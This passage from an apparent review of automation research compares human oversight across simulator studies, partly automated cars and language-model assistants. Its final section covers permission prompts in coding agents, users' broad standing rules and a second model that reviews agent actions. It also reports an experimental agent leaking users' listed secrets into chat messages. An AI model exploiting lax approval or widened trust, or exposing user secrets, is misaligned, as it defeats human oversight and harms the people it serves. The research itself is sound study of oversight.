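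Lost awareness may not fully explain the poor result for full automation. After a fault, an operator who had a pump on automatic had to switch it to manual before correcting the flow, while someone already working by hand could correct it at once. Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that awareness was worse with more automation, but their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence for slower recovery. Scores on questions about recent events barely differed, averaging 5.81 out of 6 under manual control, 5.74 at the intermediate level and 5.73 under full automation. On a question about which values were currently out of range, participants scored lowest under manual control, possibly because more values were out of range, which made the question harder. The report gives no significance tests for these differences.

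### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used only students. The strongest challenge came from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), who tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews worked through realistic procedures with software that automated varying amounts of the work. Awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, but workload and performance after a failure did not change measurably.

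Taken at face value, this result contradicts the lumberjack effect where it matters most. Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to it.

The critics first object that the experiment tested a failure in the plant rather than in the software. A relief valve stuck open, but the software that guided crews through the procedure kept working. They argue that working software should help people deal with a broken valve, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the software itself makes a mistake. In Jamieson and Skraaning's defence, real automation often goes wrong because of a faulty sensor or component elsewhere, and another critic, who accepts most of the other objections, rejects this one. Still, the experiment can't show whether people recover when an assistant is wrong, which is the most important question for AI assistants.

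The reported rise in awareness is weak evidence that crews were better informed during the scenarios. It rests on operators' ratings, made after each scenario, of which aspects of the plant had been important. Someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The ratings also came too late to capture what operators knew when the failure began.

Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only part of the predicted trade-off. As predicted, the operators rated out-of-the-loop difficulty as greater at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not suffered. That is reasonable for judging whether performance got worse, but experienced operators may sense a risk that four short scenarios do not reveal.

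Finally, the experiment had only eight crews. By a standard calculation, comparing two conditions across that many crews will reliably detect a difference only if it is somewhat larger than one standard deviation, so a moderate loss of performance could easily go unnoticed. The two researchers answered that null results are still informative and that effects outside the laboratory may be too small to matter. They may be right, but an experiment that can detect only large effects can't show that smaller ones are trivial.

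Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four simulator studies in their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. One of the four is evidently the study they published in 2020. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in after system failures. The researchers searched the scores, videos and interviews for moments when operators had lost track. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure.

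### The dispute over levels as a design tool

These results contributed to an argument with David Kaber about whether designers should use schemes of levels at all. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a response to one of Kaber's papers, Jamieson and Skraaning describe his position as a qualified defence of such schemes. Kaber accepts that the experiments often disagree and that researchers should study more realistic work. He wants finer-grained models but argues that designers should not discard a useful tool before they have a better one.

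Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a tool that predicts badly is not handy, particularly in safety-critical design. They doubt that more detail will help, because the models would need large amounts of human performance data that nobody has collected in more than sixty years. They also think the schemes stop designers from asking other questions, such as whether a control-room crew should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it.

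Some of their best evidence comes from practice. According to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, several airlines had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. Some later dropped them because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent several meetings on schemes for levels of automation asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. When the two researchers tried to classify six nuclear scenarios by automation level, they could reach almost any classification, depending on whether they counted the active controllers, the time each one ran or the number of times people intervened.

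Their reading of the experiments is less convincing. They re-examined the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not relied on students and found little sign of the predicted drawbacks. But a zero in the meta-analysis means only that a difference was not significant, and some of these experiments were tiny. One on routing drones had six participants, and another on supervising several drones had three at each level. In both, the differences in performance were in the predicted direction.

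Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex workplaces, which seems right. Levels also remain in use. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents them as part of a shared language for design. A scheme can be useful for describing who does what even if it can't predict how well people will do it. The airlines' experience is strong evidence against using a single number for a whole system, but much weaker evidence against listing who handles each stage. Jamieson and Skraaning expect that such lists would end up describing each system separately and no longer offer general predictions. A description of a single system may still be enough for someone designing one particular assistant.

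### Why the trade-off might disappear

Expertise is the most natural explanation for the nuclear results, since licensed operators know far more about their plant than students know about coloured boxes. However, training did not remove the trade-off in Idaho. Participants cut their time out of range after a fault from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, yet full automation still had the worst average. Four days of practice is little compared with a career, but the crews at Detroit and Cali were experienced. In *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) also concluded from a spacecraft-docking task that automation can impair even highly experienced operators. Expertise probably reduces this impairment but does not reliably prevent it.

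The type of task may matter more than its complexity. The nuclear crews were following a procedure, whose written steps show people where they are and what comes next. They also had no competing task. Students eliminating boxes had no such guide, and an operator steering a process continuously can fall behind within seconds. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiments changed expertise, realism and the type of task at once, so we can't tell which made the difference. To separate these factors, future experiments could give licensed operators a simple continuous task, or have students follow a procedure at different levels of automation.

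Teamwork could also help, because one crew member may notice what another has missed. But in the other procedure experiment from 2002, participants worked alone and the expected drawbacks still did not appear. The slides describe these participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is unclear what the result implies about expertise. The reported statistics suggest that there were no more than about a dozen participants.

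Low statistical power is the simplest explanation for why the expected harms didn't appear, and it applies to nearly all the studies with professionals. It doesn't explain why awareness rose in the nuclear experiment, but the choice of measure might.

The experiments on both sides also made failures easy to expect. Participants in Idaho faced two faults in every 20-minute trial. Each nuclear scenario included a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had good reason to expect another. People who expect a failure watch for it, so these experiments may understate what happens when a system fails for the first time in months.

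### Which stage to leave to the person

The evidence most favours automating the search for information and its analysis. In another Idaho study that supports this, Hall (2023) tested computer-based procedures and found some performance benefits for versions that displayed plant indicators but had no controls for operating the plant. Good analysis can still mislead, as when an assistant leaves the cheaper airline off its list, but the person at least has to interpret the results.

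It is best for only one party to generate options. If a traveller is listing flights while an assistant keeps proposing others, the traveller has to reconcile two lists. The experiment with boxes suggests that it would be better for one of them to produce the list and for the traveller to choose from it.

The case for leaving the choice to the person is reasonable but weaker than the meta-analysis suggests. The case for leaving them some of the implementation is at least as good, because students who had been carrying out their own decisions recovered faster. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight task in which a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation.

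The Idaho results suggest that an approval step may preserve some of this benefit, but those operators could also adjust the plant by hand at any time. They saw a specific proposal and a deadline, and they had practised doing the job themselves. A person who can only approve or reject proposals may not recover as well.

How much a system should leave for the person to decide and do also depends on how soon they would have to take over. In an aircraft or a running plant, a delay of a few seconds can be dangerous, so keeping the operator involved can be worth somewhat worse routine performance. If the system can stop safely and wait, as a travel assistant often can before it pays for a booking, the designer can automate more and give the person time to catch up.

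## When is shared control worse than either extreme? Evidence from partly automated cars

Shared control seems to work worst when a car drives well enough for people to stop watching but not well enough to do without them. Partly automated cars are a hard test of shared control because a car on a motorway can't stop and wait while its driver works out what is happening. Researchers can also observe what people do in these cars over weeks on ordinary roads, without staging a failure every few minutes.

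### Who has to watch the road

Carmakers and regulators use six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, defined by the engineering body SAE. Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, count levels 2 to 4 as intermediate. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being prompted. At level 3 the driver may look away, for example to read, but must take over when prompted. A level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city or fair weather, and must stop safely by itself if something goes wrong. As of April 2026 nobody in the US could buy a fully autonomous car, according to Fortune (2026), though driverless taxis were running in several cities.

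Level 2 automation requires drivers to stay as aware as if they were driving by hand, but it removes the activity that keeps them aware. Someone who steers has to look at the road, because the car drifts within seconds if they don't. A level 2 car stays in its lane whether or not anyone is looking, so a long look at a phone usually has no consequence. Van Nes and colleagues describe the driver as a backup waiting in a dormant mode, with too little to do for most of the trip and suddenly too much during a takeover. The problems with vigilance and trust discussed earlier both make it harder for this driver to stay aware.

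### Four weeks with a car that steers

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, ran the study jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Drivers could choose when to use the car's Pilot Assist, a level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts coded video of motorway driving second by second for activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as texting, eating or grooming. The table gives the percentage of driving time in which they saw such an activity.

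| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

At first, groups A and B were more careful with the system than without it, but they later became at least three times as distracted. Group C was distracted from the start. Volvo had updated the software between groups, and group C also drove more on motorways and received training that stressed the system's benefits, so we can't tell from the study why group C differed.

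The figures provide only limited evidence. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 0.6 hours of the analysed driving in weeks 3 and 4, and group A for one hour. Group A's overall rise was not statistically significant, although its increase in eating, grooming and similar activities was. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and they may have done so on easy stretches where they would have done these things anyway.

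Adaptive cruise control manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver. In weeks 3 and 4, drivers using it were distracted 9.8%, 16.3% and 17.9% of the time in groups A, B and C, less than with Pilot Assist in every group. This would be expected if steering itself keeps drivers' attention on the road.

Carmakers try to replace that lost activity with reminders. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes another IIHS study, in which 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it in a month. The car checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it issued 3,858 warnings, about half of them to people who already had a hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26% while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel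 in time to avoid the stronger warnings, but they spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else.

The design of the steering may matter more. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched its steering off if they persisted, whereas other systems that the US regulator tested paused and then resumed. The IIHS found in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers who are used to systems that switch off are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. Drivers of two cars at the same level of automation can therefore differ in how prepared they are to intervene.

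### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the car hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports when the hazard became visible in 109 of them. In 59, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though they had satisfied the car's attention checks.

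Another 111 crashes could happen only under shared control. The driver apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident when moving the wheel. Cruise control kept the car at speed, but nobody was steering. Of the 55 crashes in this group that NHTSA examined in most detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the automatic steering turning off.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive operating capabilities. That explanation of these crashes is persuasive, but crash records leave out the times a supervising driver avoided a crash by noticing the hazard and braking, so they can't show how often supervision works.

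Camera-based monitoring has not solved the problem either. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free level 2 system, hit a stationary Honda on a lit motorway in San Antonio at about 75 miles per hour, killing the Honda's driver. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight for about twelve seconds. The car warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact that he was looking away, but he looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked. He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and understood the system. Brief glances at the road could reset the timer in Ford's monitor, although they are often too short for a driver to see an unexpected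 hazard. In an experiment that the NTSB cites, people watching short clips missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of clips contained one.

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected US cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of them as fixed by January 2026. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix works, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It cited further crashes and its own preliminary tests, and noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA has apparently not published a conclusion.

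Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires an attentive driver. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. In September 2026 a member of Congress asked what the agency was doing about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths listed in redacted federal records. The fact that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

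### Worse than which extreme?

None of this proves that people crash more often with level 2 than without it. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019, which found that adding partial automation to cars with crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking did not lower their crash rates. That does not show that it raised them. An equally distracted driver should be safer in a car that steers itself than in one that doesn't, but it is unclear whether the extra distraction cancels that advantage.

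Shared control misses more hazards than a person driving alone when *m* × *s* is greater than *h*, where *m* is the chance that the machine misses a hazard, *s* is the chance that the supervising driver then misses it too, and *h* is the chance that someone driving by hand would miss it. If a person driving by hand misses one hazard in 100,000, and a supervisor misses one in 100 of those the machine has missed, the machine must miss fewer than one in 1,000 for shared control to do better. A driver may not meet 1,000 serious hazards in a lifetime, so a machine can easily seem trustworthy before it reaches that standard.

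At the other extreme, full automation, the same machine without a supervisor would miss *m*, which can't be less than *m* × *s*. Taking the driver out of the San Antonio Ford would have improved nothing and removed someone who might have intervened. Removing the person without changing the machine helps only if the person causes some crashes, as when drivers accidentally switched off the steering. Otherwise, a driverless car can be safer than a supervised one only if it has a better machine or keeps to easier roads.

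Waymo's driverless taxis do both. In the company's published analyses, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence that level 4 can work, but it isn't a controlled comparison of levels, because Waymo compared its cars with human drivers rather than supervised cars. Its sensors and software also differ from Tesla's and Ford's, and it decides where its cars may go, whereas the owner of a level 2 car can often switch the system on in conditions it doesn't suit. To isolate the effect of the level, a company would have to randomly assign similar trips to identical cars with and without a supervisor, and run enough trips to compare rare injuries.

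### Five seconds at motorway speed

Level 3 automation doesn't require drivers to watch the road constantly, so safety depends largely on how quickly they can retake control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of takeover time. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so laboratory times, like the simulator experiments, may underestimate how long real drivers take. Takeover time isn't a fixed human limit, because it varies with urgency, and drivers who have more time may simply use it.

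Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the spread of takeover times rise together, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably delay the slowest by more. For example, if the standard deviation were always half the mean, a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need four seconds when the mean was two, and eight when it was four. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, their slides about the meta-analysis, that collisions are outliers in these distributions and that the analysis covered how soon people took over, not how well.

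At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a car covers 150 metres during a five-second takeover. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres. The car must therefore alert the driver at least 214 metres before a stationary obstacle. If the alert comes at 150 metres, the driver has only 2.9 seconds to start braking, and a driver who needs five seconds hits the obstacle at full speed. At 10 metres per second, the same driver needs about 57 metres in all, so level 3 is much easier to justify in a traffic jam.

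The general condition is that a human fallback works only if

time to notice + time to regain awareness + time to act < time before harm.

The left side should reflect how a slow person performs on a bad day. Even then, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because someone can take over in time and still do the wrong thing.

At level 2 the first term has no upper limit, because the car may not detect that it needs help. The San Antonio driver would have had roughly nine seconds to notice the Honda and begin braking, which is enough time only for someone who is watching the road. At level 3 a request to take over shortens the first term, but only if the car can predict that it will need help. It can warn the driver well before the end of a suitable road, but not about a stationary car that it hasn't detected. Level 4 removes the person from the condition, and the car has to stop safely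 by itself.

### When software can wait

Many software tasks meet the condition easily. A drafted email harms nobody until someone sends it, and a code change can't damage the live product until someone deploys it. If the agent waits before sending or deploying, the person can take an hour or a weekend to work out what it has done.

Undoing an action works too, if the person notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Suppose an assistant books a flight that the traveller can cancel for free within 24 hours. If it reports the date and the airport, a traveller who reads the message that evening can catch a mistake. If it reports only that the booking succeeded, the traveller may not discover the wrong date until check-in three days later, although reviewing the details would have taken only a minute. Cancelling can also become costly before the 24 hours are up, because the assistant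 may already have booked a hotel and a transfer around the wrong flight.

The condition fails when harm is immediate, as when an agent makes a non-refundable payment, messages a client, publishes a password or deletes files that have no backup. A person watching such actions in a log is in much the same position as a level 2 driver, and a fast agent may take ten more steps before the person finishes reading about the first.

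Waiting must also be safe. An airline may release a seat while the assistant waits for an answer. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable. That agent would do better to stop before the move begins, when the person can take as long as they need to answer.

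## Does a middle level work for assistants built on language models?

An agent that can wait gives people time to catch up, but they may not use that time. A student can file AI-written notes without reading them, and an office worker can send an AI-written reply after a glance. Several experiments since 2025 have tested whether people stay better informed, or in better control, when the assistant leaves part of this work to them.

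### Notes on a lecture

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, recruited 30 students who said they found note-taking hard. Each student watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes, with a different level of help for each video. At the lowest level, the software showed a running transcript. At the middle level, it showed a short summary of the last few sentences about every 15 seconds. At the highest level, it produced finished, structured notes every minute or two. Students could drag any of this text into their own document, edit it or ignore it, but they couldn't replay the video.

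The students then answered five questions from memory. The average score was 13.88 with summaries, about 11.9 with transcripts and 10.28 with finished notes. When students could look at their notes and revise their answers, the average rose to 15.29 with summaries and 12.12 with finished notes. A full set of notes therefore did not make up for what students had failed to take in. One student had expected the finished notes to help but couldn't remember where in them to look.

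Chen and colleagues think the summaries helped because students still had to select and organise the material, which made it easier to remember. The students' editing supports this, since they reworded 40% of the summary pieces they put into their documents but only 8% of the pieces they took from finished notes. They typed a similar number of words by hand at all three levels, so the benefit did not come from writing more. Transcripts leave the same decisions to students, but students found them much harder to read while the lecturer kept talking.

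Timing could also explain the result. Summaries appeared while the lecturer was still on the subject, so students who had lost track could catch up immediately. Finished notes arrived up to two minutes later. The experiment varied the timing, length and polish of the text together, so separating their effects would require another experiment, perhaps with delayed summaries.

All three videos were about language models, had the same lecturer, and, at ten minutes, were much shorter than a normal lecture. The study had no comparison group that took notes without AI. Ten students ignored the finished notes and wrote their own, but they chose to do so, so they can't serve as one. The questions also tested knowledge of the lecture, not of what the AI had put in or left out. Knowledge of the lecture is close to awareness as human-factors researchers define it, but not quite the same.

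Two experiments on reading did include people who took notes without AI. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, compared using a language model, taking notes and doing both. More than 400 students at seven English schools took part, according to Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*. In a test three days later, students who had taken notes, with or without the model, did better than those who had used only the model.

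Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, found no such difference. Their 32 participants made margin notes in six ways, ranging from receiving an AI summary to writing without AI. Two hours later, the median score was 4 out of 6 for documents with AI summaries and 5 out of 6 for all the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Further experiments with a day's delay or harder texts also found no significant difference. This may be because participants had to choose the passage for each note themselves, even when the AI wrote the whole note. They could also reread the text, whereas students who stop paying attention in a lecture miss that part.

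### When the automation gets it wrong

Poor notes do no damage to anything else, but an assistant that edits a user's document sometimes changes it wrongly. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) compared two assistants of this kind. Twenty people used them in Google Sheets, a spreadsheet program, and Figma, a design program that none of them had used before. AutoCopilot tried to do the whole task from a typed request. GuidedCopilot gave illustrated instructions and offered to automate only routine steps, such as sorting a column. Users could correct the details of each automated step before starting it themselves.

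With GuidedCopilot, people completed an average of 88.5% of the steps in Sheets and 55% in Figma. With AutoCopilot, they completed 35% and 20%, and nobody finished a whole task.

Much of the difference came from dealing with mistakes. A user might ask AutoCopilot to colour the quantities above 40 in one column and see it colour the entire sheet. People then undid the change, reworded the request and tried again. Khurana and colleagues counted 192 trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot and 89 with GuidedCopilot. About 144 of the AutoCopilot attempts involved undoing something wrong, while about 13 of the GuidedCopilot attempts corrected wrong automation. More than half of the GuidedCopilot attempts were improvements, such as resizing a shape. Six of the 20 participants gave up on AutoCopilot altogether.

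Small steps make recovery easier because the user sees an error before anything else depends on it and, if an automated step fails, can follow the instructions to do it by hand. One participant worried that an assistant doing everything at once might go wrong partway through and that everything would then have to be undone.

But the comparison put full automation at a disadvantage. Khurana and colleagues built AutoCopilot to fail in the ways they saw commercial products fail. It often broke down when a request called for several functions, and they chose tasks that needed several stages of help. More capable agents would get the colouring right, so the completion rates are a poor guide to current products. The difference in recovery may last longer, because an agent that does more before anyone checks its work leaves more to undo. But GuidedCopilot both did less and gave lessons, and the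 experiment can't show which helped, so people might have recovered just as well with AutoCopilot and an illustrated manual.

In this experiment, people's feeling of control matched what they could do. Eighteen of the 20 participants felt more in control with GuidedCopilot in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma.

### Feeling in control of messages

The match disappeared in an experiment on agents that send messages for their users. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 450 people use an agent that took their place in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Beforehand, participants listed things they didn't want the others to know, such as a debt or a medical appointment. At the lowest level of autonomy, they approved or edited every message. At the highest, the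 agent sent everything and they could only watch. At the middle level, the agent sent messages by itself but asked first if a second model detected sensitive information.

For 150 participants, a third of the total, the agent had access to everything on their list, and it put at least one of each person's secrets into a message. The table shows how these participants responded.

| Autonomy level | Noticed sensitive information | Noticed it and removed at least some |
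|---|---|---|
| Agent asks before every message | 31 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Agent asks only when it detects a risk | 34 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Agent sends everything | 29 of 50 | Not possible |

People at the middle level felt more in control than those who approved every message, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They also worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more. Zhang and colleagues add that they were better at spotting leaks, but the difference was three people out of 50, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 percentage points worse to 24 points better). Slightly fewer of them took a secret out. The study therefore found no measurable increase in their actual control.

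Of the 50 people who approved every message, 19 did not notice a leaked secret that they had listed themselves minutes earlier. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because each agent wrote only five messages. Zhang and colleagues do suggest, though, that constant requests for approval can tire people and weaken their sense of control.

The middle level also depends on the detector, which missed about one leak in six, and when it misses one, the agent sends the secret without asking. Zhang and colleagues replaced eleven participants for whom the detector had missed a leak and never given a correct warning, so that everyone at the middle level would experience a real handover. That makes sense in a study of how people react to handovers, but it leaves out the people for whom this level would have worked worst.

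Limiting what the agent knew was more effective than changing its autonomy. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the listed secrets from the agent, it leaked none, and privacy concern among people who approved every message fell by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale. Moving to the middle level while the agent still had the secrets lowered concern by 0.79 points. With the secrets withheld, 86% of the people who approved every message felt in control, the highest share in the experiment. The middle level therefore made people feel more in control only when the agent had secrets to leak.

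### Replying to email by answering questions

In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern. People felt less in control even though they kept the final say. The system turns the requests in an incoming email into multiple-choice questions, such as whether the user will take on a committee role. It then drafts a reply from the answers, and the user can edit the draft before sending it.

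Twelve people in Japan replied to six emails by answering an AI's questions, six by writing instructions for an AI and six without AI. Answering questions gave them the weakest sense of having written the reply and of controlling its content. Yet they could ignore the questions, add their own answers or rewrite the draft, and nothing went out until they sent it.

They were also more satisfied, reported a lower workload and found it easier to understand what the sender wanted. They worked faster, but Miura and colleagues measured speed in characters of finished text per second, which favours an AI that writes long drafts. Independent readers rated the replies higher than those written without AI, but not clearly higher than those written from the users' own instructions.

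The experiment did not test whether people understood or remembered the emails better. A five-day field study with eight people gives some reason for doubt. Three felt less in control, and one described going from author to editor. Another found the emails easy to understand while answering them, but later couldn't always remember the exchange when a professor asked about it. This is only one person's account, so it can't show that the system harms memory.

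Users may also have had less control over the wording, but nobody measured this. A person who picks from the offered answers may never think of a better one, and one user in the field study sent phrases they would not normally use. So users' weaker sense of control may have been partly accurate. The same may be true of chatbot users whose corrections do not last.

### What people prefer

Students in the lecture experiment preferred the finished notes, from which they learned least. They said these notes saved effort and were well organised. When asked whether reading the AI's text had improved their understanding, they gave finished notes an average of 5.23 out of 7 and summaries 4.83, although their test scores were higher with summaries. The preference was not strong, since usability ratings for the two did not differ significantly. The summaries also did not take measurably more mental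 effort overall.

Not everyone prefers more automation. Joshi and Vogel's readers gave their top ranking to AI summaries with a few blanks to fill in, followed by complete AI summaries and then writing without AI. Most of Khurana and colleagues' participants preferred GuidedCopilot. The six who preferred AutoCopilot were mainly men who worked in computing, and they were comfortable fixing what it produced.

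People can also want more say than is good for their results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with three kinds of help from the same language model. An "advisor" proposed trades for the player to accept or change, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposals, and a "delegate" traded for the player. The advisor was the favourite of 44% of players and the delegate of 19%, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The model's proposals were better than the players', but players often changed or ignored them when using the advisor or the coach. The experiment measured earnings, so it does not show whether people who delegated knew what the model had traded for them.

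These preferences make sense if people judge an assistant by what they can see while using it. Users of AutoCopilot saw the wrong cells change colour. Students given finished notes saw a tidy page and found out how little they had learned only when they took the test. Players who overruled the advisor never saw what its trade would have earned. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that users will rate too much automation highly in satisfaction surveys when the harm from not knowing something comes later. A traveller might give top marks to an assistant that books the whole trip, then discover at the airport that they don't know which terminal their connecting flight leaves from. Developers could find such gaps by asking test users a few factual questions as well as what they liked.

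### Is the middle best?

The four main experiments did not all measure the same thing, and some of their apparent agreement comes from counting a feeling of control as actual control.

| Experiment | Awareness | Actual control | Feeling of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: lecture notes | Tested on the lecture; best with summaries | Not measured | Discussed in interviews only |
| Khurana and colleagues: spreadsheets and design | Not tested | Measured through task completion and recovery; better with guidance | Higher with guidance |
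| Zhang and colleagues: group chat | One yes-or-no question about leaks; no clear difference | Measured through secrets removed; no better in the middle | Higher in the middle when the agent had secrets |
| Miura and colleagues: email | Self-rated only | Not measured | Lower with AI-written questions |

Only the lecture and group-chat experiments compared a middle level with both a lower and a higher one, so only they could have found that a middle level was best. Khurana and colleagues did not test working without an assistant, and Miura and colleagues did not test an assistant that replied by itself. In the group-chat experiment, the middle level was best for how people felt, but not clearly best for awareness or actual control. The only direct evidence that a middle level keeps people best informed is therefore the lecture experiment, which used 30 students and three short videos.

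The results better support a narrower idea, that people should keep doing some of the work. Students who assembled notes from summaries had to choose and reword, and GuidedCopilot's users carried out many of the steps. Both groups did better on a real measure. People who approved messages or picked from suggested answers mainly reacted to what the model had produced, and neither experiment showed that this kept them better informed. The narrower idea also fits the simulator finding that people recovered faster when they had been carrying out their own decisions. But Joshi and Vogel's results count against it, because people who wrote their own notes understood the text no better than those who answered the AI's questions or filled in blanks.

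A decisive test would have the same agent make the same mistakes at every level. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this, but with only 50 people at each level. They would have needed about 1,000 at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they found, six percentage points.

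## Does asking permission for each action keep people in control?

Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, ran an experiment with more than 1,000 participants. It showed each of them a dangerous command in the middle of a session with a coding agent, and most approved it. In August 2026, partly because of this result, the company stopped asking for approval of each action by default on most of its plans. In a smaller experiment with people outside the software industry, this kind of prompt seemed much more useful.

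### How permission prompts work

A coding agent does much of its work by running commands, lines of text that tell a computer to do something, such as install a package or delete a folder. A permission prompt stops the agent before one of these actions and asks the user to allow or deny it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This mode corresponds to level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

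Users can also tell the agent to stop asking. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes the answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which creates a standing rule that lets the agent take similar actions without a prompt. Some rules are much broader than they look. Unlike a rule for a code formatter, which permits little else, a rule that allows any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete or upload files.

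Many developers have already largely stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing commands to run without approval. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

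*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on automated review that users could not see into or control much.

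### A second model in the person's place

Claude Code's auto mode replaces permission prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Users who had chosen a different default could keep it.

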